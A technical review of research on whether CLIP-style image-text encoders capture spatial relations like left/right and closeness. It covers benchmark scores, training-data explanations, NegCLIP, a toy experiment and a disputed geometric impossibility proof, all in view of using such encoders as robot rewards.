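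Comparing two images against the same caption removes this problem, because a bias toward the caption raises both scores equally. It is also closer to how a reward model is used, since the goal sentence stays the same while the camera image changes. But the encoder may score one image higher whatever the caption says. When Mostajabdaveh and Zhou compared photographs with their upside-down copies, CLIP ranked the upright one higher 68.9% of the time with the correct caption and 66.0% of the time with the opposite caption. Nearly all of its apparent success came from a bias toward upright images.

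### Current native scores

Li and colleagues tested the main off-the-shelf encoders on the five balanced sets. The table includes two CLIP-type encoders, LAION-2B and MetaCLIP, that other groups trained on their own data. LAION-2B is named after a public collection of about two billion captioned web images, and MetaCLIP is from Meta.

| Test set | Guessing | CLIP | LAION-2B | MetaCLIP | SigLIP 2 |
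|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARO, left/right | 50% | 49.64% | 49.13% | 50.33% | 49.95% |
| COCO-spatial, left/right and above/below | 50% | 45.30% | 43.07% | 48.51% | 49.01% |
| What's Up, object and furniture | 25% | 26.96% | 27.70% | 27.70% | 29.17% |
| What's Up, two objects on a tabletop | 50% | 53.67% | 50.00% | 51.41% | 51.69% |
| Visual Spatial Reasoning, left/right | 50% | 53.87% | 51.96% | 54.62% | 54.70% |

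(COCO-spatial is one of the sets that Kamath and colleagues made from existing photographs.)

The top row is the most precise, with 3,918 items, and chance would rarely move a score on it by more than 1.6 points. All four encoders are within that margin of 50%. SigLIP 2, released four years after CLIP, is no better at telling left from right. The other sets have between 354 and 1,201 items, so differences of three to five points on them mean little. The bottom row also overstates the encoders' accuracy, because Li and colleagues used the correct answers to choose each encoder's cutoff between "true" and "false". Outside that row, only LAION-2B's 43% is clearly too far from 50% to be chance, and it is worse than guessing. Replacing the images with unrelated ones changed these twenty scores by at most 4.4 points in either direction. Li and colleagues also tested encoders that other researchers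 had fine-tuned for composition, and most of those scores were near chance too.

The same encoders do recognize the objects. Li and colleagues cut the ARO photographs in half and compared the object names with each half separately. The cut supplies the position, so the encoder only has to recognize which object is in which half. CLIP got left and right correct in 83.67% of cases and SigLIP 2 in 88.46%. A method that locates each object in the patch features reached at least 89% on the same items for all four encoders in the table.

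A month later, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou published a larger test using image search. From 118,287 photographs, they selected those showing, for instance, a dog to the left of a sofa, and compared each with photographs showing a dog to the right of one. The caption stayed the same, so a preference for one caption could not affect the result. Ten encoders, including versions of all four in the table, ranked the correct photograph above an incorrect one in 51.0% to 52.7% of comparisons for left and right, and in 49.7% to 52.7% for above and below.

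These figures are precise enough to show that 12 of the 20 results are slightly better than guessing. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou note that the difference is about what one would expect from habits of composition, such as a tendency for certain objects to appear on one side. It is too small to be useful in practice. When the right photograph competed with 20 wrong ones, it came first in 4.5% to 5.9% of left/right searches, compared with 4.8% for random order.

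The result is consistent with the failure of the 2022 agent that was supposed to place a yellow block to the right of a red one. It doesn't prove that the agent failed because the encoder couldn't tell left from right, since photographs of dogs and sofas differ in many ways from images of a simulated table.

Native scores are above chance for some relations, however. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou held the caption fixed and compared two of the four-way photographs from What's Up, one with an object on a piece of furniture and one with the same object under it. Some encoders were at chance, but the best reached 72.8%. CLIP and SigLIP 2 gain even more on actant swap. This may be because these relations change how the objects themselves look. A mug under a table is often in shadow or partly hidden, and a person who pushes has a different posture from a person who is pushed. Moving a mug from the left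 of a table to the right changes the appearance of either object much less. If so, the encoders succeed here by recognizing appearance, as they do with the kneeling humanoid.

### What the tests say about closeness

The reward that dipped in 2022 concerned closeness, which these tests barely measure. Yuksekgonul and colleagues removed "near" and "next to" from ARO because swapping the two objects would have produced another true caption. What's Up covers on, under, left, right, in front and behind. The five balanced sets contain only left/right, above/below and depth relations. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou also compare photographs with their mirror images, but mirroring does not change the distance between objects, so that method cannot measure closeness either.

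Only *Visual Spatial Reasoning* includes proximity. Its proximity category consists of "by", "close to", "near", "far from" and "far away from". It excludes "next to" and "touching", the relation annotators chose most often. Liu and colleagues report only an overall score for CLIP, 55%, which doesn't show how well it handles proximity. *Incorporating Structured Representations into Pretrained Vision & Language Models Using Scene Graphs* (2023) breaks down results on this dataset by category, but it leaves out CLIP because the task requires a true-or-false label.

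Liu and colleagues report proximity results for three other models, VisualBERT, LXMERT and ViLT, which process image and text together. They fine-tuned these models on part of the dataset. Accuracy on proximity was close to 75% when the test captions involved kinds of objects that also appeared in training, but it fell to about 50% when the test used only new kinds of objects, a particularly steep drop compared with other relation categories.

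Their explanation is that "near" has no fixed meaning in meters or pixels. A person near an oven is usually much closer to it than a person near a train is to the train, so a model has to learn a different standard for different objects. Human annotators also disagreed unusually often about "near" and "close to". The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The test with new objects has only 616 items across all relations, which leaves few for proximity. A model that had merely learned which pairs of objects annotators tended to call near would also show the same drop on new objects.

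If the explanation also holds for CLIP, the model would probably do poorly on spatial relations between simulated pucks and blocks, which rarely appear in web captions. But results from fine-tuned models that process image and text together can't be assumed to apply to CLIP's native score.

The results on left and right don't show whether an encoder can reward closeness either. A score that ignores word order fails the swap tests, but it could still reward closeness if "next to" tends to accompany pictures of things close together. Even an encoder that distinguishes "near" from "far from" might not give a usable reward. It could tell touching blocks from blocks at opposite ends of a table and still score a two-centimeter gap higher than no gap.

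A suitable test would keep the goal sentence fixed, move one object toward another in small steps, and repeat this with many pairs of objects and camera positions. It would also include a caption that only names the objects, as a control. None of the four benchmarks does this. The only direct evidence described so far about CLIP's native score on closeness is one short series of simulator images, one agent that failed to push a puck, and seven attempts to put an apple beside a bowl.

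## The view that training never required the encoder to learn relations

The near-chance scores on left and right may arise because an encoder can do very well in training without representing where objects are. Yuksekgonul and colleagues made this argument when they published the ARO benchmark in 2022. In 2023, Kamath and colleagues supported it by counting how often web captions mention placement.

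The argument starts from the contrastive loss, which the encoder lowers by scoring an image's own caption above the others in the batch. Those other captions come from unrelated web pages. Suppose the image shows a Bernese mountain dog under a table. A batch of 32,768 captions may well include several about other dogs, so recognizing the breed helps, as Kamath and colleagues point out. But the batch will hardly ever include another caption that differs only in saying "on" instead of "under". An encoder that recognizes the breed and the table can already pick the right caption, so learning the relation would barely lower the loss further.

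Yuksekgonul and colleagues call this a shortcut, meaning a rule that solves the training task without the ability the task seemed to need. They describe the resulting model as a "bag of words" because it treats "the horse is eating the grass" as an unordered list, which is enough to pick that caption out of thousands about other things. SigLIP uses a different loss, but the argument still applies because its batches are also random.

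### How often a batch tests a relation

Some wrong captions name the same objects as the right one but in a different arrangement, so only the arrangement rules them out. If one caption in a million is like this for a given image, then with batches of 32,768, about one image in 30 has such a caption in its batch. For the other 29, the encoder can identify the right caption without using the arrangement.

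The figure of one in a million is invented, and it is probably much too high for "left" and "right". Kamath and colleagues counted how often twelve spatial phrases appear in LAION-2B, a public collection of web captions, after filtering out non-spatial uses such as "under $25". The last column of the table below multiplies some of their shares by the batch size.

| Phrase | Share of captions | Expected number per batch of 32,768 |
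|---|---|---|
| in front of | 0.0862% | 28 |
| behind | 0.0489% | 16 |
| above | 0.0422% | 14 |
| on top of | 0.0134% | 4.4 |
| under | 0.0097% | 3.2 |
| to the left of | 0.0005% | 0.16 |
| to the right of | 0.0005% | 0.16 |
| All twelve phrases | 0.2191% | 72 |

The arrangement of two objects helps the encoder tell two captions apart only if both captions state it, because "a cat and a dog" fits the animals either way round. Only about one batch in 23 contains two captions with "to the left of" or "to the right of", and those captions would still have to name the same two objects. *SuperCLIP* (2025) concludes more generally that rare details are so unlikely to appear together in one batch that learning them by contrast is nearly impossible without enormous batches.

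Captions are easy to match to their images even when every caption in the batch contains a spatial word. Kamath and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on four million such captions in batches of 2,048. The loss fell to about 0.01, which corresponds to a probability of about 99% for the right caption, but accuracy on What's Up rose only from 31% to 33%.

The counts come from LAION-2B, not from the captions that OpenAI used to train the original CLIP. They also leave out "next to", which Kamath and colleagues mention as a casual phrase that people may prefer to "to the left of". "Next to" may therefore be more common, but captions that contrast with it probably aren't, because they would have to describe the same two objects and mention that they stand apart.

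### Why captions leave placement out

Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, explain the rarity of spatial words with the philosopher Paul Grice's theory of conversation, in which speakers try to tell listeners as much as they need to know and no more. Someone describing a photograph of a cat on the left of a dog will usually write "a cat and a dog", because "left of" would add detail nobody asked for, give one animal undue prominence, and leave unclear whose left is meant. People do use spatial words when a large, fixed object helps to locate a smaller one, as in "a poster above a bed", but they tend to avoid them for two objects of similar size that are equally easy to move, such as two toy blocks on a table.

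The researchers tested this by asking people to caption 100 photographs under different instructions. With the ordinary instructions from COCO, a standard collection of captioned everyday photographs, 8 captions in 100 described a spatial relation. With instructions that asked for the positions of objects, 21 did. The relations were visible and people could describe them, but they left them out of ordinary captions by habit. The same paper includes a stricter count of LAION-2B, in which the researchers checked samples by hand to see whether the relation was visible in the picture. They found such relations in about 0.1% of captions, while the word "black" appears in 3.2%.

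Even when captions contain spatial words, the encoder can often learn little from them. Kamath and colleagues (2023) found a caption with "right behind you" that was a joke about a late bus, with no bus in the picture. Some terms are ambiguous, as "in front of" can mean nearer to the camera or ahead of someone who is facing sideways. Prepositions also vary more in appearance than colors do. A ball under a desk looks very different from a ball under water, whereas black shoes and a black horse share a visible color. The nouns often make the relation predictable too, since a house is above the water and a dog is more often under a table than on it.

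"Background" is an exception because it is both spatial and common, appearing in 0.84% of LAION-2B captions, nearly four times as often as the twelve phrases together. Kamath and colleagues used this to test whether frequency matters. They took photographs of one object in front of another and had two LAION-trained versions of CLIP choose which object was "behind" the other. The average accuracy was 52%. When the captions put one of the objects "in the background", accuracy rose to 67%.

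The jump fits the training explanation, since the encoders did better with the word that appeared more often in their training data. But the photographs were the same both times, so the image embedding must have held some information about depth that scoring with "behind" did not reveal. This counts against the view that the image encoder learned nothing about relations, and fits better with the view that the score cannot capture what the encoder holds.

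### Retrieval with scrambled captions

The shortcut argument also assumes that recognizing objects is enough to match images with captions. To test this, Yuksekgonul and colleagues scrambled the words of every caption in two standard retrieval tests and checked how often CLIP still found the right match. In a second version, they cut each image into pieces and shuffled those instead.

| What CLIP received | COCO: right caption ranked first | COCO: right image ranked first | Flickr30k: right caption ranked first |
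|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 50.3% | 30.1% | 78.4% |
| Nouns and adjectives shuffled | 42.0% | 24.4% | 69.0% |
| All words shuffled | 34.1% | 20.5% | 58.7% |
| Image in 4 columns, shuffled | 41.0% | 25.6% | 69.9% |
| Image in 9 pieces, shuffled | 28.4% | 20.9% | 55.9% |

With the words of each caption shuffled, CLIP still ranks the right image first among COCO's 5,000 in 20.5% of cases, far above the 0.02% expected from random choice. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call the losses from shuffling marginal, but that understates the effect on CLIP, which loses about a third of its correct matches. Some of that loss may come from the shuffled text being unlike CLIP's training data, and some from losing details such as which adjective belongs to which noun. A fairer test would train a model on word lists from the start. Yuksekgonul and colleagues cite such an experiment by Tejankar and colleagues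 (2021), in which training on bags of words did little harm to image classification, but classification doesn't require relations either.

A control experiment in the same paper may be better evidence than the scrambling. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained CLIP further on COCO with the ordinary loss. It got better at retrieval: the right caption came first for 59% of images, up from 50%, and the right image for 42% of captions, up from 30%. They also had the model choose between a caption and four scrambled versions of it, where guessing would be right 20% of the time. Here accuracy fell from 46% to 36%. So CLIP became better at the task it was practicing and less sensitive to word order, as one would expect if word order hardly helps with that task. (The original 46% also shows that CLIP was never literally a bag of words.)

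CLIP's text encoder may even do worse than a bag of words on spatial terms. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) describes a test in which researchers changed a color or a spatial relation in a caption, then measured how well they could recover the new label from CLIP's text embedding and from a plain list of the caption's words, which preserves words such as "left". The embedding kept 94% of the list's above-chance accuracy for colors and 19% for spatial relations. When the caption consisted only of the edited sentence, the figures were 98% and 52%. The shortcut argument predicts this pattern, since colors help to find the right caption in a random batch and spatial relations rarely do.

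### NegCLIP: putting rivals into the batch

If batches contain too few rivals, one can add some. Yuksekgonul and colleagues did this by fine-tuning CLIP on COCO with hard negatives, and they called the result NegCLIP. A language-processing program takes each caption and swaps two of its nouns, adjectives, adverbs or longer phrases. In a caption about a horse that eats grass and a zebra that drinks water, for example, the two animals may change places. A batch of N images then comes with N true captions and N altered ones. With $y_j^-$ for the embedding of an altered caption, the loss for picking the right caption for image i becomes

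$$-\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j}e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}+\sum_{j}e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j^-}}$$

The other half of the loss, for picking the right image for a caption, does not change, because no image matches an altered caption. When picking the right caption for an image, an encoder that ignores word order gives a caption and its altered copy the same score. The right caption's probability then cannot exceed one half, so the caption-picking half of the loss cannot fall below log 2, or 0.69. The total loss, which averages the two halves, therefore cannot fall below 0.35, however well the encoder recognizes objects.

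For each image, NegCLIP also draws one of the three most similar COCO photographs, as measured by CLIP, and adds it to the batch with its true and altered captions.

NegCLIP's fine-tuning with hard negatives raised average accuracy on ARO's relations from 59% to 81%, while the same fine-tuning without them reached 63%. The gain does not extend to left and right, where NegCLIP scored 50.26% in the balanced test by Li and colleagues. This result is consistent with the training explanation, because COCO captions seldom mention left or right, so swapping their words gives the encoder little practice with either.

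Swapping words has a more basic flaw when the relation is closeness, because the swapped caption is still true but training would treat it as wrong and lower its score. Yuksekgonul and colleagues kept such relations out of ARO but describe no similar filter for the training captions. A useful hard negative for "next to" would have to change the distance, either in the caption ("far from") or in the image.

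Later researchers have had language models write the wrong captions and image generators draw pictures to match them. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) points out that these methods are expensive and sometimes produce faulty negatives, and questions whether constructing negatives is a promising direction.

### Left and right in a row of ten pixels

If the problem lies in the data, an encoder with the same loss should learn relations once its training data require them. Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026) tested this in *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models*, using very simple images and captions. Each image is a row of ten pixels. Each object is a number that fills one pixel, so object 17 always looks the same, and empty pixels are 0. The captions read "17 is in the image" or "17 is on the left of 19".

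A typical run used 20 kinds of object. All of them appeared alone in some training images, but only 15 appeared in pairs. The training set included ten images of every ordered pair of those 15, with the objects in random positions. The test used pairs made from the remaining five kinds, which had never appeared beside another object in training. For each test image, the right caption had to score higher than every other caption in the training and test sets.

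Unlike web captions, the captions in this world include many that differ only in which object is on which side. The 15 kinds of object form 210 ordered pairs, which give 2,100 images of pairs, and there are 100 more images of single objects. Each batch contained 50 images, making it more than 600 times smaller than CLIP's. Even so, for an image of 3 to the left of 8, a batch contains on average about 0.22 captions with the two objects reversed. Over 10,000 passes through the data, the encoders compared each image of a pair with its reversed caption about 2,000 times.

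The models learned to tell left from right. Even a version with a single layer in each encoder matched 82% of the images of unseen object pairs with the right caption, and 89% when there were 25 kinds of object. An encoder that recognized both objects but guessed their order would have scored 50%.

Adding more kinds of object made a large difference to these results, while adding more layouts per pair made little. This is probably because an encoder can learn a handful of pairs one by one, but with hundreds of pairs a general rule is easier to learn. Web data already include many kinds of object, so if the finding carries over, they lack captions that state the relation. Spreading such captions over many kinds of object would then help more than adding photographs of the same two objects in new positions.

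Yamamoto and colleagues then worked out how the image encoder does it. Each pixel enters the network as the sum of two vectors, one for its content and one for its position (the position embedding). Each of the encoder's four attention heads assigns every pixel a number called a logit, turns the logits into weights, and uses them to compute a weighted sum of the pixels' vectors. The class token collects these sums and becomes the image's embedding. If a head gives both objects the same weight, its sum is the same for both arrangements, even though the vectors include position. The sum includes the contents 17 and 19 and the positions of the third and seventh pixels, but not which object was where.

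So a head has to weight the two sides differently. In the trained encoder, the part of the logit that comes from position rises or falls steadily along the row, and Yamamoto and colleagues call this an attention gradient. With made-up numbers, suppose that content contributes 1.0 to the logit of object 17 and 1.4 to that of object 19, and that position adds 0.3 per pixel from the left:

| Arrangement | Logit of left object | Logit of right object | Right object's share of the weight |
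|---|---|---|---|
| 17 on pixel 3, 19 on pixel 7 | 1.0 + 0.9 = 1.9 | 1.4 + 2.1 = 3.5 | 83% |
| 19 on pixel 3, 17 on pixel 7 | 1.4 + 0.9 = 2.3 | 1.0 + 2.1 = 3.1 | 69% |

This head gives more weight to the right-hand object, whichever object it is, so the two arrangements produce different embeddings. Other heads give more weight to the left-hand object. The rule works for objects that never appeared in pairs, as long as the difference due to position (1.2 here) is larger than the difference due to content (0.4). If the two objects were on neighboring pixels, position would contribute only 0.3, and this head would give more weight to object 19 on either side. With an even gradient, the two arrangements are therefore hardest to tell apart when the objects are close together.

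To check that the encoder relies on the gradient to tell the objects' order, the researchers removed parts of the logits from the trained encoder. Removing the main position term lowered accuracy on unseen pairs from 82% to 55%, and removing all three position-dependent terms lowered it to 50%. The encoder could still recognize which two objects were in the image, but not their order. The same gradient appeared when the researchers placed the objects on a four-by-four pixel grid, where accuracy on unseen pairs was 98%.

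When the captions used both "left of" and "right of", a single-layer text encoder failed on unseen pairs, but a two-layer one succeeded. CLIP's text encoder is much deeper, so a lack of depth is unlikely to explain why it misses spatial relations.

These results show that the contrastive loss itself does not prevent encoders from learning relations. But Mostajabdaveh and Zhou cite a proof that contrastive training can also produce an encoder that matches images and captions well while staying insensitive to changes in how the words combine. The outcome must then depend on the data, the architecture and the course of training, and training in the toy world differs from training on photographs in all three. The toy world's objects never vary in size or appearance, nothing appears behind them, and its captions mention only the objects and the relation.

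Yamamoto and colleagues leave open whether the same mechanism arises in large models trained on natural images. There is reason to doubt it, since CLIP models that Mostajabdaveh and Zhou trained on photographs still performed at chance even when every caption stated a true relation. The toy world also doesn't test whether encoders learn closeness. "17 is on the left of 19" is equally true whether the objects are one pixel apart or nine, so training didn't require these encoders to record distance, just as it didn't require CLIP to.

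## The view that one vector compared by cosine cannot represent relations

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is CLIP ideal?* that better captions cannot fix CLIP's failure to represent spatial relationships. They set out to prove that comparing two single vectors by cosine cannot capture both which objects are in a picture and how they are arranged. If they are right, retraining CLIP will not fix the problem, and a similarity reward for "a yellow block next to a red block" can never be reliable.

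### What an ideal encoder would have to do

Kang and colleagues ask whether any placement of images and captions on the unit sphere in N dimensions can meet a short list of conditions, regardless of which network produces it. They deliberately consider a small world with at most N kinds of object, no two of which overlap in meaning, and with one representative image and one word for each. Objects can have attributes such as color, a location ("x to the left"), or a relation to another object ("x left of y"). If no placement works in this small world, none can work in the real one, because the real world contains the small one.

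Write i(x) for the embedding of an image of x, t(x) for the embedding of its name, and i(x, y) for the average embedding of images that show x and y in every possible arrangement. Condition 1 concerns content. An image must score higher with the name of an object it shows than with the name of an absent one (1.1):

$$i(x)\cdot t(x)>i(x)\cdot t(y),\qquad i(x,y)\cdot t(x)>i(x,y)\cdot t(z)$$

Two images of the same object in different colors or locations must also be more alike than images of different objects (1.2):

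$$i(x_{\text{red}})\cdot i(x_{\text{blue}})>i(x_{\text{red}})\cdot i(y),\qquad i(x,g_1)\cdot i(x,g_2)>i(x)\cdot i(y)$$

Here g stands for a location or a relation. Condition 3 concerns space. Moving an object must change the embedding (3.1), and so must changing the relation between two objects (3.2):

$$i(x,g_1)\cdot i(x,g_2)<1,\qquad i(x,g_3,y)\cdot i(x,g_4,y)<1$$

Finally, "x left of y" must be more like "x left of z" than like "x right of z" (3.3):

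$$i(x,g_1,y)\cdot i(x,g_1,z)>i(x,g_1,y)\cdot i(x,g_2,z)$$

Condition 2 makes similar demands for attribute binding, which means keeping track of whether the car or the dog is red. Condition 4 does so for negation. The proofs aim to show that a placement which meets Condition 1 must violate each of the others. (In the abstract, Kang and colleagues go further and rule out any two of the four abilities together.)

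### From two objects to a sum

The first step, Lemma 1, fixes where an image of two objects must lie. Kang and colleagues look for the unit vector v that is as close as possible to the two objects shown and as far as possible from all M − 2 others:

$$\max_{\|v\|=1}\; v\cdot\Big(i(x_1)+i(x_2)-\sum_{j=3}^{M}i(x_j)\Big)=\max_{\|v\|=1}\; v\cdot\Big(2\,i(x_1)+2\,i(x_2)-\sum_{j=1}^{M}i(x_j)\Big)$$

They assume that the vectors for all M objects sum to about zero, because vectors in a high-dimensional space point in all directions. The best v then points along i(x₁) + i(x₂), so the embedding of an image of two objects is the normalized sum of the objects' vectors.

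For attributes, they treat "red" as adding the same small vector to whichever object is red. The vectors for a red car and a black ball then have the same sum as those for a black car and a red ball. For negation, they derive that "not a chair" must point directly away from "a chair". "Not a chair" and "not a penguin" are then no more alike than "a chair" and "a penguin", although many pictures fit both negations.

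### The spatial step

The argument about relations is in the supplement to *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025). An image of x and y in a particular relation has to stay near their average, so its embedding has a large part along i(x, y) and a small perpendicular part, e, that carries the arrangement:

$$i(x,\text{left of},y)=(1-\delta)\,i(x,y)+e_L,\qquad \|e_L\|=\sqrt{2\delta-\delta^2}$$

with δ much smaller than 1. For "right of", Kang and colleagues choose the opposite vector, −e_L, to put the two scenes as far apart as possible.

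They then compare three images of the same two objects. Here is one set of pictures that fits their requirements:

| Image | Where both objects are | Which object is further left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | left half | x |
| 2 | left half | y |
| 3 | right half | x |

Image 1 shares its location with image 2 and its relation with image 3. Kang and colleagues require image 1 to be more similar to both than to a neutral image that shares neither, such as x on top of y in the center. This holds only if e₁·e₂ and e₁·e₃ are both positive.

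To find the vectors, they again maximize. Each image goes as close as possible to the captions that fit it and as far as possible from those that don't. Write l for what the captions about location contribute and r for what the caption about the relation contributes, with l and r perpendicular. Up to a common factor, the result is e₁ = l + r, e₂ = l − r and e₃ = −l + r, so

$$e_1\cdot e_2=\|l\|^2-\|r\|^2,\qquad e_1\cdot e_3=\|r\|^2-\|l\|^2$$

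The two products are always negatives of each other, whatever weight the captions get, so they cannot both be positive. Kang and colleagues conclude that no placement can represent location and relation together.

Their next lemma matters even more for rewards, because it concerns "beside". An object beside another may be on its left or its right, so they place the caption "x beside y" midway between the captions for "left of" and "right of". The opposite vectors for left and right cancel, leaving the embedding of "x and y". The caption would then fit any picture of the two objects, however far apart they were.

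### Inequalities treated as maxima

The weak point is that the proofs solve for maxima, while the conditions are only inequalities. Condition 1.1 requires only that an image of x and y score higher with either name than with the name of any absent object. A region of the sphere satisfies this condition, and images with different arrangements of x and y can have different embeddings within it.

The sum in Lemma 1 does not generally maximize the expression, either. The average of many randomly directed vectors is close to zero, but their sum gets longer as their number grows. With 100 mutually perpendicular object vectors, the v that maximizes the expression has a cosine of only 0.14 with the sum in Lemma 1, because the terms for the 98 absent objects outweigh those for the two present ones. The object vectors do sum to zero if they form a regular simplex, an evenly spaced arrangement that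 Kang and colleagues assume in their proof about negation.

A single placement that satisfies all the inequalities is enough to refute the claim that none exists. Here is one, worked out for illustration and not taken from any of the papers. Give each object two directions of its own, one for its presence and one for its side. For A these are a and r_A, for B they are b and r_B, and all of them have length one and are mutually perpendicular. Then set

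$$\text{A left of B}=\frac{a+b+0.3\,(r_A-r_B)}{\sqrt{2.18}},\qquad \text{B left of A}=\frac{a+b-0.3\,(r_A-r_B)}{\sqrt{2.18}}$$

and give each image the same vector as its caption. An image of A left of B scores 1 with its own caption. It scores (2 − 0.18)/2.18 = 0.835 with the reversed caption and (1 + 0.09)/2.18 = 0.5 with "A left of C".

To check the other conditions, let the vector for A alone be a, and let the vector for A on the left or right be a ± 0.3r_A, normalized. Giving an object a color adds 0.3 times another direction, specific to that combination of object and color.

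| Condition | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | An image of A is closer to "A" than to "B" | 1 > 0 |
| 1.1 | An image of A and B is closer to "A" than to "C" | 0.677 > 0 |
| 1.2 | Red A is closer to blue A than to B | 0.917 > 0 |
| 1.2 | A on the left is closer to A on the right than A is to B | 0.835 > 0 |
| 3.1 | A on the left differs from A on the right | 0.835 < 1 |
| 3.2 | "A left of B" differs from "B left of A" | 0.835 < 1 |
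| 3.3 | "A left of B" is closer to "A left of C" than to "A right of C" | 0.500 > 0.417 |

The placement satisfies every inequality in Conditions 1 and 3. Kang and colleagues also require different captions to have different vectors, but here "A left of B" and "B right of A" have the same one. Because the inequalities are strict, a tiny shift can separate the two captions without breaking any of them. The placement also agrees with Lemma 1, since the average of the two arrangements points along a + b.

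It does fail the stronger test in the supplement. Images 1 and 2, which share a location but have opposite relations, score 0.835 with each other, while a neutral image with its own perpendicular component would score 0.917 with image 1. Adding a location component that is positive for left and negative for right would only reproduce the contradiction Kang and colleagues derived.

The contradiction disappears if opposites are represented by perpendicular directions instead of opposite signs. Each object gets one direction for being the left-hand object of the pair and a perpendicular one for being the right-hand object. The left and right halves of the picture are treated the same way, and every direction has weight 0.3. Image 1 then scores 0.924 with both image 2 and image 3 but 0.847 with the neutral image, and every comparison in the table still comes out the right way. So the contradiction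 comes from giving opposites opposite signs, which Conditions 1 and 3 don't require.

"Beside" can have its own direction too. Let n stand for closeness, let the caption "A beside B" be a + 0.3n + b, and let the weight of n in the image grow from 0 to 0.3 as the gap closes:

| Weight of n in the image | 0 (far apart) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 (touching) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with "A beside B" | 0.978 | 0.990 | 0.998 | 1.000 |

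The score rises at every step and peaks at the goal. Nothing about cosine similarity rules out a well-behaved reward for closeness, then, at least with two objects in view. (With three, a single direction for closeness could not tell which pair was close.)

These placements show only that suitable vectors exist. A network might be unable to compute them from pixels, or training might never find them. The placements also use two directions per object, so a 512-dimensional embedding has space for only 256 objects. A realistic vocabulary would have to share directions, which would shrink the margins. Because each object has its own direction for "left", an encoder built this way would also have to learn the relation separately for every object.

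### Replies to the proof

Later papers treat the result differently. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou cite it in its strong form, as ruling out an embedding that represents spatial relations together with any of content, attribute binding or negation. Li and colleagues describe it more cautiously, as a result about an idealized embedding. Li and colleagues' own theorems concern scores that treat the two objects symmetrically, and do not cover the cosine of two pooled embeddings.

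*The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (Lo, 2026) gives the fullest reply, a mathematical proof. It keeps Condition 1.1 and also requires each image to score higher with its own caption than with the caption of any different scene, by a fixed margin. An N-dimensional embedding can meet all these requirements as long as no scene contains more than N/2 objects, or 256 objects when N is 512. Any proof that binding is impossible must therefore make further assumptions. Lo's proof arranges the object vectors so that, for any small set of them, some directions rank that set above all other objects. Those directions form an open cone, which has room for a separate vector for each way of pairing the same objects and colors.

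Lo discusses attributes, not spatial relations, and leaves open whether Conditions 1.1 and 1.2 could conflict when there are many objects and attributes. The small placement above doesn't answer that question, because it gives every object plenty of room.

Lo also derives a limit that does follow from geometry. Suppose that two captions with the same words in different pairings both have a cosine of at least 1 − δ with a neutral caption that merely lists the words. Then for any image, the gap between their scores is at most

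$$\|t(c)-t(c')\|\le 2\sqrt{2\delta}$$

where c and c′ are the two captions. An encoder that puts similar wordings close together has less room to tell them apart. But current encoders are nowhere near this limit. In a version of CLIP, captions such as "a red car and a blue dog" and "a blue car and a red dog" were 0.24 apart on average, against a ceiling of 0.94. All 18 text encoders that Lo measured used between 25% and 35% of the available distance.

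Lo instead blames the shortage of rival captions in training, meaning captions with the same words in a different pairing, as Yuksekgonul and colleagues did. Lo also estimates how little incentive this gives a model to learn the pairings. With one wrong caption per image, ignoring which color belongs to which object raises the loss by at most p log 2, where p is the chance that the wrong caption is a rival, plus a term that is tiny if unrelated captions are easy to reject. If p is one in a million, p log 2 is about 0.0000007.

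In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) trained pairs of small encoders from scratch on synthetic scenes with several objects. When the training data included enough combinations of properties, the encoders learned to recognize both the individual properties and the objects that combined them, including combinations they had never seen. Kang and colleagues had argued that these two abilities conflict. This work again concerns attributes rather than spatial relations, but the encoders that learned left and right in rows of ten pixels also had only one vector per image.

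Uselis and colleagues also found that Lemma 1 describes the real CLIP fairly well, even if the conditions don't force it. In one set of rendered two-object scenes, sums of object vectors accounted for 75% to 84% of the variation in CLIP's image embeddings. However, a sum can still preserve the pairing. If the vector for "red cube" is not just the sum of the vectors for "red" and "cube", exchanging the colors changes the total. In the placement above, "A left of B" is likewise the sum of a vector for A on the left and one for B on the right.

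### Scoring the whole map

Kang and colleagues concluded that any remedy must give up the single vector. Their method keeps CLIP frozen and compares every word vector with every patch vector. This produces a dense cosine similarity map, a table with up to 30 rows and 197 columns. For "a dog left of a cat", the row for "dog" shows which parts of the picture match that word, and the order of the rows shows which noun came first.

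A small network with two convolutional layers turns the map into a score. It has to be trained, partly because in the raw maps the word for an object often has a low similarity with the patches that show it. Relation words such as "left of" have no particular appearance, so their rows are mostly noise. Kang and colleagues replaced these rows with random numbers that stay the same for each word and act as a label for the relation. They trained the network on about 20,000 examples with hard negatives, including photographs in which they had swapped the contents of two objects' bounding boxes.

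| Accuracy | What's Up | COCO, spatial | Visual Genome, spatial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| CLIP | 30.5% | 48.9% | 51.5% |
| NegCLIP | 33.2% | 46.1% | 47.2% |
| Map, trained on synthetic scenes | 62.6% | 65.6% | 64.4% |
| Map, trained on COCO photographs | 63.7% | 72.4% | 67.0% |

Li and colleagues object that Kang and colleagues did not check how much of the gain came from the captions' wording alone. This objection is weak for What's Up, because each of the four captions is right for one of the four photographs, so a scorer that did not use the image would get 25%. The frozen encoder's patch and word vectors must therefore contain usable information about how the objects are arranged.

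Kang and colleagues also ran comparisons that they took as support for the proof. On the same synthetic scenes, they fine-tuned CLIP and trained a small network to score the two pooled embeddings. The two models scored 25.5% and 25.4% on What's Up. But a small transformer that read the same maps as the convolutional network, and replaced it, scored only 29.4%, although the maps clearly held the information. Failure to learn a relation from so little data is therefore weak evidence that the input lacks it.

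Without the fixed rows, accuracy on What's Up fell from 62.6% to 48.6%. The rows also make the scorer depend on a list of known relation words. On a part of the VL-Checklist benchmark with relation words outside the list, the version trained on synthetic scenes scored 50.6%, no better than CLIP's 50.8%. A version trained on captions with swapped nouns, which used a language model to extend the list, scored 63.5%.

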